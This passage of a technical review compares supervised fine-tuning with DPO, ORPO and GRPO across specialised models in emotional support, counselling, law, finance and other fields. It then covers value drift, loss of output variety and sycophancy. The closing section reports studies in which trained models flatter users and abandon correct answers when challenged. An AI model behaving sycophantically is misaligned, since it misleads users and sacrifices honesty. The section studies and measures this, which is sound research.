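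Overfitting, which Tahir also mentions, is a simpler explanation for the poor SFT result. A model that has memorised phrases from 50 conversations may respond well to some patients and badly to others. Consistent with this, fidelity varied more between sessions after SFT (a standard deviation of 8.0) than before training (5.8) or after ORPO (5.0).

### Pairs built from the choice of strategy

Researchers on emotional support often label each reply with a strategy, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or suggesting an action. A well-written reply can still use the wrong strategy, and models tend to overuse a few strategies. Some builders therefore create preference pairs that contrast strategies. For example, *ChatThero* (2025), on addiction recovery, describes DPO on replies based on 18 strategies from two kinds of therapy, with GPT-4o ranking the replies.

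*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) used a tree search to build preference pairs. Starting from 100 dialogues, GPT-4o-mini tried different strategies at each turn, continued the conversation and scored the results, with the choice of strategy making up 70% of the score. Replies on high-scoring branches became the chosen ones, and low-scoring alternatives at the same point became the rejected ones. The resulting data set, ESC-Pro, has 423 dialogues. The researchers compared models trained on it with DPO to models trained with SFT on a subset of the same data, so the figures compare DPO and SFT as alternatives rather than as successive stages.

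Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, ran DPO after SFT on 1,040 human dialogues. They used the SFT models' mistakes as the rejected replies and the human supporters' replies as the chosen ones. A language model identified the mistakes using examples that three psychologists had labelled. In the joint version, one model picks the strategy and writes the reply. The separate version splits these tasks between two models, each with its own preference pairs.

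The table gives results for the untrained model, SFT and DPO, in that order. Accuracy is the macro-F1 score, out of 100, for choosing the right strategy from eight. The two studies used different test data, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Pairs and model | Strategy accuracy | Strategy bias (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8, 31.3, 34.5 | 1.18, 2.65, 1.11 |
| Tree search, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8, 21.5, 23.2 | 2.47, 2.45, 2.09 |
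| Tree search, Gemma 2 9B | 31.3, 31.4, 35.8 | 1.33, 1.55, 1.23 |
| Joint, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1, 20.3, 19.0 | 2.17, 0.31, 0.30 |
| Joint, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1, 20.0, 19.9 | 1.03, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Separate, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1, 21.4, 21.8 | 1.92, 0.27, 0.22 |
| Separate, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7, 21.4, 22.9 | 1.62, 0.23, 0.15 |

With the tree-search data, DPO led to more accurate strategy choices than SFT on all three models. Llama's much higher bias score after SFT is misleading. The bias measure gives the eight strategies preference scores that average 1, then takes their standard deviation. The highest possible value is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, when one strategy has all the preference. Llama reached this maximum after SFT, but its accuracy was 31.3, and a model that always picked the same strategy couldn't score above 12.5. Llama was probably still using several strategies when the measure hit its ceiling.

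Human ratings support the tree-search result more clearly. Three crowd workers compared 100 replies from each model. They found the DPO model's reply more acceptable in 68% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 20%. They rated the DPO model's reply more effective in 58% and the SFT model's in 16%.

The search itself mattered on two of the three models. When Zhao and colleagues picked the rejected strategies at random, accuracy fell from 34.5 to 31.8 on Llama and from 35.8 to 29.9 on Gemma, where it ended below SFT. On Qwen it fell only from 23.2 to 22.9, so the resource-intensive search added almost nothing.

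ORPO trained on the same pairs beat SFT by only 0.2 to 2.3 points of accuracy across six comparisons, about what one would expect given that its loss is mostly imitation. Tahir's 7.4-point gap between ORPO and SFT looks unusual by comparison. The scales differ, but the gap could also come from different training settings, such as a learning rate that was too high for SFT.

In *DecoupledESC*, SFT again produced most of the gain in strategy accuracy. Joint DPO then slightly lowered accuracy on both models, while separate DPO raised it by 0.4 and 1.6 points. GPT-4.1-mini rated 100 replies for empathy on a five-point scale. Joint DPO raised the rating by 0.07 and 0.19 points, and separate DPO raised it by 0.14 and 0.25. Three psychologists preferred separate DPO to joint DPO, but they didn't compare either with SFT. Even with separate DPO, only 27% of replies were free of errors.

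In some joint pairs, both replies use the right strategy but one is badly written. Models trained on these pairs did worse than models whose rejected replies also had the wrong strategy. Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting the badly written reply also penalises its strategy. If the model names the strategy first, however, the strategy's log-probability is the same for both replies and cancels out of the margin in the DPO loss. Such a pair therefore gives the model no direct training signal about strategy, which may be enough to explain the worse results.

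### Data that therapists have checked

None of these pairs came from therapists ranking replies. The closest is the data set in Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. Twenty language models wrote replies to about 26,000 messages from people seeking help, and GPT-4o scored the replies on seven principles the researchers drew up with experts in social work and psychiatry. Replies whose scores differed by at least one point formed about 36,000 pairs.

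Two psychotherapists then checked 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 184 cases and the other in 170, and they agreed with each other in 174. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the therapists about as often as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had already removed pairs with similar scores, so this result applies only to fairly clear cases.

Researchers trained Llama instruct models with DPO and had GPT-4o compare the replies with its own. The 8-billion-parameter model won 29% of comparisons before training and 73% after DPO. When the models were told to match GPT-4o's reply length, the figures were 19% and 49%, so much of the apparent lead over GPT-4o came from longer replies. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own replies, ranked by a reward model, raised the win rate to 77% even with the length instruction. The comparison included no SFT-only model, so it didn't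 test whether imitating the chosen replies would have worked as well.

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) includes an SFT model. It studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor can fail by dropping the subject or by arguing back. The researchers took such moments from 133 expert-labelled sessions and trained versions of Qwen3 8B on replies to them. An LLM judge from another model family compared each version with the untrained model, so a 50% win rate means no change.

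| Version | Better at keeping the goal in view | Better at respecting the client |
|---|---|---|
| No training, added instruction in the prompt | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against dropping the subject | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against arguing | 40% | 61% |

As in Tahir's study, both SFT and DPO started from the instruct model. SFT made the model worse at keeping the goal in mind and no better at respecting the client. DPO training against arguing made it somewhat more respectful but somewhat less persistent, and persistence fell in all nine runs across three models. Adding one instruction, without any training, made the model more respectful of the client than any of the trained versions.

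DPO to stop the model dropping the subject had no clear effect, because the untrained model made that mistake in only 8.5% of its replies. DPO with scripted bad replies also failed. The model learned to rank them lower, but its own replies stayed the same because it would never have written the scripted ones. Only pairs that used the model's own bad replies changed what it wrote. This supports the approach in *StageWell*, which used faulty replies from SFT models as the rejected replies.

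Developers without access to therapists can use other people's judgements. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They ran SFT on 42,503 well-rated comments, then DPO on 4,390 pairs based mainly on votes, then more DPO on 675 pairs based on crowd workers' ratings. Raters gave the first DPO model 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, against 2.93 for the original comments and 4.27 for GPT-5-nano. The raters saw no replies from the SFT model, so we can't tell from their ratings what the votes added. The average reply grew from 239 words after the first round of DPO to 331 after the second.

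### Why SFT helps in one study and harms in another

How much SFT improves a model depends a good deal on how strong the model was to begin with. In *StageWell*, the four models scored between 1.44 and 3.56 for quality before SFT and between 3.75 and 3.97 after it, so the weakest gained most. The joint models in *DecoupledESC* converged in the same way. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of them before and after SFT.

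| Quality rated (1 to 5) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.55 → 3.30 | 4.35 → 3.31 |
| Professionalism | 2.53 → 2.61 | 3.21 → 2.52 |
| Empathy | 1.89 → 2.29 | 2.36 → 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.38 → 2.12 | 1.76 → 2.06 |

SFT brought both models to almost the same level on all four qualities. Empathy improved for Qwen but fell slightly for Llama, although both were trained on the same examples. Chen and colleagues' model had even less room to improve, since it already averaged 2.92 out of 3 for staying focused on the goal.

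Example quality matters too, but good examples don't guarantee a good SFT model. The human replies in a sample of the *DecoupledESC* pairs scored 3.2 to 3.3 for empathy, about a point above the models trained on such replies. In Scarlatos and colleagues' study, the SFT tutor that imitated human tutors also scored well below them. Tahir's examples were the best half of a larger set and came from a much bigger model, so poor quality is unlikely to be the main reason fidelity dropped.

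The amount of data is a more likely reason. The StageWell conversations provide roughly 100,000 replies for SFT, about 80 times as many as Tahir's 50 transcripts contain. Tahir's test was also harder on an overfitted model, because each session ran for 25 turns and the model had to continue from its own earlier replies. Training the same model on 50, 500 and 5,000 transcripts would show how much of the harm came from the small data set.

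The tests also favoured SFT to different degrees. The StageWell judge gave higher scores to responses that followed the six-step plan in StageWell's SFT examples, so the fine-tuned models had an advantage over the untrained ones. Tahir used published scales for therapists, which matched the training transcripts less directly.

When SFT makes a model worse, the SFT model is a poor baseline for judging preference training. ORPO's fidelity score was 7.4 points above the score of Tahir's SFT model, but only 3.2 points above that of the instruct model, which had no further training.

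## Reports from builders of other specialised models

Specialists' time is expensive, so it makes sense for a builder in car repair or mortgage lending to try a free, general preference set before paying specialists for one in their own field. Several builders have reported their results with one kind or the other. Each report covers one pipeline, usually with one run of each version and no control that gives the SFT model more SFT on the chosen replies.

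### Models trained on general preferences

*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes DiagnosticSLM, a model that Hitachi is preparing for vehicle technicians. The team further pre-trained the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 on 206 million tokens about cars, then applied SFT with about 20,000 automotive examples written by GPT-4o and 52,000 general ones. They used UltraFeedback for DPO because they had no automotive preference pairs.

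On 876 multiple-choice questions modelled on mechanics' certification exams, the model scored 44.4% after SFT and 45.3% after DPO. The gain is eight questions, about half the standard error of either score. It is just as compatible with no effect as with the benefit from preference training that Kumar and colleagues infer. Adding automotive examples to the general SFT data made far more difference, raising the score by 6.6 points from 37.8%. DPO took three times as much computing time as SFT (144 GPU-hours against 47).

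AMALIA is a 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, which many models confuse with the more common Brazilian variety. DPO on preferences from a general-purpose reward model improved AMALIA overall but made it worse at mathematics and at following instructions. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe sampling 32 replies from their SFT model for each of 200,000 prompts and using the reward model to pick the best and worst of each 32. They suspect that it scored replies higher when they didn't strictly keep to the task.

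They then built preference pairs for each weakness. In one group of data sets, the original SFT answers were the chosen replies and the SFT model's own answers were the rejected ones. For mathematics, they paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, as the Olmo team had done. Some Portuguese skills had also declined, so they added 180,000 Portuguese pairs. Public data sets, including UltraFeedback and several on safety, brought the total to 478,000 pairs.

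| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers in Portuguese school exams | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Portuguese linguistics | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Writing European rather than Brazilian Portuguese | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Choosing the European Portuguese word | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| MMLU | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 52.4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.3 | 47.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the first three tests, which are closest to the model's intended use, and all three scores rose. The word-choice test has only 70 sentences, and the drop in its score amounts to three of them. Instruction following ended well above the SFT score, but mathematics fell by 6.4 points despite the targeted pairs. GSM8K and BBH require written working followed by an answer that a program checks for an exact match, so a change in how the model formats its answers could explain part of the loss.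 Simplício and colleagues publish no scores for the first set of pairs, so it is unclear how much the new pairs recovered.

### Models trained on preferences from the field

For *StatLLaMA*, a 3-billion-parameter statistics model, the researchers started from the instruct version of Llama 3.2 and tried several mixtures of SFT data. For the preference data, they had Gemini write 2,382 pairs about statistics and added 2,393 public pairs about mathematics. They then compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and rewards each by how its score compares with the group's average.

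The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), 287 multiple-choice questions from an introductory college-level statistics course, and school science questions (ARC). The version numbers are the researchers' own.

| Model | GSM8K | Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| SFT version 2 | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Version 2, then GRPO (three settings) | 54.0 to 57.2 | 40.1 to 40.4 | 35.3 to 39.9 |
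| Version 2, then DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| SFT version 3.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 | 36.8 |
| Version 3.3, then DPO | 57.2 | 41.5 | 41.1 |
| SFT version 3.4 | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Version 3.4, then DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

DPO never added more than one correct answer in statistics, even though half its preference pairs were on that subject. It mainly restored general ability that SFT had damaged, but the instruct model still scored higher on mathematics and science. The mathematics pairs may explain the recovery on GSM8K, but not the one on ARC.

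The researchers conclude that GRPO was unstable and that DPO gave the best balance of statistical and general skill. They ran both methods on only one of these SFT models, version 2, where GRPO lost between 1.4 and 4.6 points on GSM8K and DPO changed no score by more than 0.7. DPO did better mostly because it changed the scores less. The two methods also used different data, so the result is weak evidence of how GRPO would perform with good settings.

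DPO clearly hurt performance when the pipeline began with the base model. GSM8K scores fell from 33.9% after SFT to 27.9% after DPO, and from 36.5% to 27.0% in a version that also had general instruction training. The researchers think these models followed instructions too poorly to learn from the preference pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues had solved their cold-start problem with 1,000 SFT examples, but a much larger SFT stage wasn't enough here.

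The published StatLLaMA had one more stage, 150 steps of SFT on questions and answers about statistics. This left the mathematics and statistics scores almost unchanged but returned ARC to 40.6%, its score before DPO.

#### Finance

In finance, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) used preference training for a narrower purpose in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*. Their model, Llama-Fin, started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 instruct model. After a first stage that mixed further pre-training with SFT, the model still made mistakes in multi-step problems such as those in exams for financial analysts. So they sampled solutions from it and had GPT-4o judge them. Some preference pairs contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. For others, GPT-4o found the first wrong step and corrected it, and the pair contrasted the wrong step with its correction.

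In the ablation in *Domain-adaptive Post-training For Financial LLMs*, Ke reports that DPO improved every task in two groups and three of five in another. Results were mixed in a fourth group, where Ke suspects that some tasks were too easy for better reasoning to help. The team also tried financial, general and mixed data at each stage. Mixing in general data reduced forgetting during further pre-training and, to a lesser extent, during SFT. In the DPO stage, financial pairs alone did about as well as a mixture, so builders of financial models can probably leave out general pairs, at least when starting from an instruct model.

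Other finance builders have kept only one of the two stages. *FinDPO* (2025) turns labelled news and tweets into preference pairs and runs DPO on an instruct model, with no SFT, to produce a model that judges the sentiment of financial news. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) keeps SFT but follows it with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards instead of preference pairs. That model lost some of its existing financial ability after ordinary SFT, and averaging its weights with those of the starting model made this decline smaller.

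#### Law

Training on preference pairs from the legal field made a Taiwanese legal model worse. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter chat model further pre-training on legal text, then SFT on general and legal instructions. They then applied either DPO or ORPO to the resulting model. In each pair, the chosen reply was the reference answer and the rejected reply was the model's own.

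| Task | Chat model | After SFT | SFT, then ORPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and judicial exam questions (662) | 24.9 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Law journal questions (242) | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.3 | 28.5 |
| Conclusions of court symposia (1,854) | 51.4 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 43.9 |

The exam questions have four options, so DPO returned the model's score to the level of guessing. The symposium result is the most reliable, because a fall of nine points there represents about 170 more wrong conclusions. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method of pairing replies was unsuitable, that the data varied too little and the model overfitted, or that they chose poor settings.

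The training settings are a likely cause of the damage. The DPO stage used a $\beta$ of 0.01, low enough for the model to move very far from its reference. The pairing rule also marked the model's answer as worse without checking whether it was wrong, so a correct conclusion worded differently from the court's would have become a rejected reply. Simplício and colleagues paired some of their data in the same way without a similar collapse, so the rule alone probably doesn't explain the damage.

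#### Mortgages

The mortgage model has the most convincing preference data but the least informative scores. In *Mortgage Language Model*, Jain, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences between model-written replies inside their company, Firstsource, and selected pairs by how far apart experts had rated the two replies. The published training settings imply roughly 70,000 pairs.

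One team built two models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and further pre-trained both on mortgage documents. The first classifies and summarises, and had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The second answers questions and had no SFT on mortgage data. To restore its ability to follow instructions, the team subtracted the weights of Meta's base model from those of its instruct model and added the difference to the mortgage model. They then ran DPO.

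Jain and colleagues report that an LLM judge scored their finished pair above Meta's instruct model for summaries (4.58 against 3.99), classification (2.6 against 1.2) and question answering (4.09 against 4.0). They also report that 92.9% of experts preferred their system to all the alternatives. They give no scores from just before DPO, so training on the experts' preferences might account for most of the improvement or none of it. Their direct evidence for DPO is that its loss fell, which can happen even while good replies become less likely.

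### Whether the field's own preferences are necessary

Among these builders, only the Llama-Fin team compared preference data from its own field with other data, and Ke's summary includes only the comparison between financial pairs and a mixture. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested more directly how well preferences from one field carry over to another. In one part of the study, the target field was news summaries, but the human preferences came from summaries of Reddit posts. They also made synthetic news pairs, with a larger model's summary as the chosen reply and the original human-written summary as the rejected one.

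The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano chose each model's news summary over a human one, after SFT and then after DPO. Both models started as base models.

| SFT examples | Preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 36.1 → 38.3 | 39.0 → 40.1 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 57.3 → 68.5 | 40.4 → 66.9 |
| News | Reddit | 54.9 → 56.8 | 38.2 → 60.4 |
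| News, by the larger model | Synthetic news | 83.4 → 78.5 | 70.5 → 72.3 |

Training on Reddit preferences improved news summaries when the SFT stage had included news, by more than 20 points for Olmo, but added only 1 or 2 points when it hadn't. Models trained on the synthetic news pairs scored highest, but most of that gain came from imitating the larger model's summaries, and DPO afterwards lowered Llama's score. The evaluation also favours these pairs, because they train the model to beat the same kind of human summary that its output is compared with. Training on them also made the models' summaries of the same article much less varied.

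Results differed on a second task. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Olmo on preferences from an engineering forum, its win rate on cooking questions fell by 8 or 9 points compared with SFT alone. Engineers and cooks may value different things in an answer, or the forum votes may have been a poor guide to the judge's preferences, since the win rate on engineering questions also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%, with SFT on both forums.

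General preferences therefore seem to be enough for qualities that fields share, such as short summaries that cover the main points, provided SFT has already taught the model the field's material. They are riskier where the field has its own standard. For example, general preference data gives a reward model no particular basis for scoring "comboio", the European Portuguese word for a train, above the Brazilian "trem". Even in such fields, the law model's results show that the origin of the pairs matters less than whether the chosen reply is actually better.

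The value of general preference pairs also depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues note that Meta's training of the Llama 3 instruct model included DPO, so a builder who starts from that model already has general preferences in the weights. The mortgage team probably picked up some too when it added the instruct model's weight difference. For these builders, another set of general pairs is likely to add little, and the money is better spent on pairs that target a known fault. DiagnosticSLM and AMALIA both started from base models, so general pairs are a more sensible purchase for them.

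### Limits of builders' reports

Builders seldom report failures of preference optimisation. The failure in Taiwanese law was a side result in a paper about further pre-training. Published cases probably overstate how often preference optimisation helps, and nobody knows by how much.

Builders also change several things at once. An earlier mortgage model, made by applying SFT to an instruct model with 29,000 questions and answers, scored 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about mortgages. The later system scored 64.1%, after the team had added further pre-training, the weight difference and DPO, and replaced one model with two. Similarly, the second AMALIA mixture differed from the first in its pairing rules, languages and public data sets.

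Choosing the best of many versions also inflates scores. The StatLLaMA researchers used the three benchmarks they report to choose among eight SFT versions, four GRPO runs, three DPO runs and five versions of the final step. The finished model answered 11 more of the 287 statistics questions correctly than the instruct model, a margin that selection and chance could largely explain.

Most of these tests are multiple-choice, which is the most serious problem for anyone building a chatbot. When Kumar and colleagues rewrote their exam questions so that models had to answer in words, Phi-3.5-mini fell from second to fifth among the six small models they tested in both forms.

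Training can even raise one kind of score and lower the other. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on their legal tasks, using only SFT. Its accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 27.2% to 37.8%, but the mark GPT-4o gave its exam essays fell from 74.3 to 62.0. They did not test DPO or ORPO on the essays, the only task that required the model to write at length.

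## Behaviour measured during and after each stage

A test score at the end of training doesn't show when the model changed or what else changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of their models throughout both stages and asked each copy the same 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT set most of the models' stances, often very early, and preference optimisation on commonly used datasets changed them less.

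### Stances on contested topics

The researchers used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They ran SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

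After SFT on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by just 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both results match the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither data set was built to teach opinions. A clinic that trains a model on its own transcripts may likewise pass on its staff's attitudes to alcohol or vaccination without meaning to.

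Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. They used DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.05 to 0.24 across all methods and all three topics in their table. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. They describe the shifts from this training as "minimal to no value drift", which understates these figures.

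They argue that the shifts are smaller because the chosen and rejected replies usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting reply was chosen, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

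The researchers attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ did let PPO move the model further. For DPO, they report that a smaller $\beta$ gave smaller shifts, which contradicts what the DPO derivation implies for a fully trained model. But $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a run with a small $\beta$ may have made less progress in the same number of steps.

These were all general assistants, but the explanation matches Tsai and Chen's account of why DPO did little to strengthen the medical content of their healthcare model's replies.

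### Reply length and style

Both stages can lengthen or shorten replies. SFT made Llama 2's clinical notes too wordy, and DPO then brought them closer to the required format. In LLUMI, the model trained on Reddit votes, a second round of DPO lengthened the average reply by more than a third. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which studied general assistants, found that SFT on friendlier replies shortened the average reply from 877 to 734 characters. The training examples seem to matter more than the stage, but builders have an extra reason to check length after DPO because LLM judges tend to score long replies higher.

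Models can also carry one field's style into another. Karouzos and colleagues asked a Llama model trained on an engineering forum why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. It explained how the vegetables absorb fat and keep the bird from sticking or burning, but hardly mentioned flavour. The researchers then scored cooking answers with a second LLM judge, instructed to penalise the style of the wrong field. After SFT and DPO, the model's win rate was 57.6% with this judge and 61.5% with the ordinary one. The drop was similar after SFT alone, from 60.1% to 57.1%, so DPO added little to the problem. But a model with SFT on a cooking forum also lost 3.5 points, so the stricter judge may have penalised something other than engineering style.

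Training on another model's text can leave a recognisable template. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with SFT and then DPO on a larger model's news summaries. About 10% of Llama's summaries followed a pattern that begins "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the larger model's and 0.2% of human ones. The similar rates for the two models suggest plain imitation, since DPO tends to exaggerate a difference, as it did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' work. Karouzos and colleagues didn't count the template after SFT alone, so this is a guess.

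### Variety of replies

For several years, researchers mostly blamed preference training for making models repetitive. In an influential early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts from 7-billion-parameter models and compared the replies' wording, meaning and logical consistency. The replies varied much less after RLHF than after SFT alone. On some measures, even replies to different prompts became more alike. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of finished replies differently.

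Newer measurements show that SFT can remove more variety than DPO does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

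| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions went through the same kinds of training on different data. The Think model's SFT examples came from only two models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct SFT run started from the Think SFT model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost, so broader examples can partly reverse the loss. DPO probably removed little variety from the Think model because little remained after SFT. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with neither SFT nor DPO, preserved 93% of its variety.

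More varied wording can hide this kind of loss. In the Think model's short stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety is welcome because it consists of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on IFEval.

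Most of the evidence from narrower models comes from summarisation. In the study of Reddit and news summaries, Karouzos and colleagues scored variety of meaning at 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO and 0.32 after ORPO. For models trained on the larger model's news summaries, the score fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with DPO and similar methods, while PPO and GRPO kept it at 0.22 and 0.25. A hospital may want every summary of a discharge note to read much the same, but a person who returns to a counselling chatbot every week probably won't want such similar replies.

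The closest measurement of variety in specialised dialogue is the strategy bias reported in *DecoupledESC*, the study of emotional support. SFT on human conversations made the models use the eight strategies much more evenly, and joint DPO hardly changed that. This result covers only the choice of strategy, but it shows that SFT can *increase* variety when the examples are more varied than the starting model's output.

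### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues also tested models on inputs unlike their training data, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies. RLHF generally did better than SFT on these inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs differed more from the training data.

Newer DPO results partly match earlier ones. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on Reddit summaries and measured how often an LLM judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

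| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

The news win rates given earlier for Reddit-only training (38.3% for Llama and 40.1% for Olmo) are for DPO without SFT. When SFT came first, DPO raised Llama's win rate on news by 22 points, so the Reddit preferences carried over well even though SFT included no news.

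DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts even more, by 30 points, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs widened. The researchers conclude that DPO specialises too much and that GRPO avoids this. But GRPO's gap is small because it improved so little on Reddit posts, and its news summaries were not meaningfully better than DPO's. On these figures, a builder who cares about both kinds of input would still choose DPO.

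When the researchers ran SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit pairs, the model won 67.8% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 56.8% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries between the two stages raised these figures to 91.9% and 65.6%, though part of the gain may come from the extra training. Builders whose preference pairs and SFT examples come from different sources could still try a short round of SFT on the chosen replies before DPO, much as Rafailov and colleagues advised for public data sets.

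### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Many researchers blame preference training, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three openly published general models. The cells show sycophancy scores, in percent, for the base model, after SFT and after preference training.

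| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering or indulging the user in personal advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT raised the scores for personal advice 27 to 35 points above the base model's. SFT accounts for only part of the increases in the table, since most of SmolLM3's rise in agreement with opinions came from another stage between pre-training and SFT. Olmo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions (11.7 points) came from reinforcement learning after DPO, although a program checked the answers in that stage.

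*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned correct answers to multiple-choice questions when challenged with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO. Replacing DPO with more SFT on the chosen replies from the preference data produced less than half of that increase.

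The cause seems to be which models wrote the preference pairs. Half of Olmo's preference data pairs replies from Qwen3 32B with replies from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often on this test. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different writer models, the log ratio of the two writer models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

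The pairs look harmless. Only 11 examples in the data set involve a user correcting a fact, and the model gives in to the user in none of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also failed to locate the signal, and removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a different detector reduced the behaviour only slightly. DPO seems to have shifted the model in the general direction from a small Qwen model to a large one, and the model learned to give in to users as part of that shift.

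The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 give in slightly less often. The size of the effect differs partly because Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful challenges, including arguments and citations. The SFT model already gave in to those 60.5% of the time, so DPO had less room to raise the rate. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a mixed pool of models. When the researchers replaced those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's rate of giving in more than doubled.

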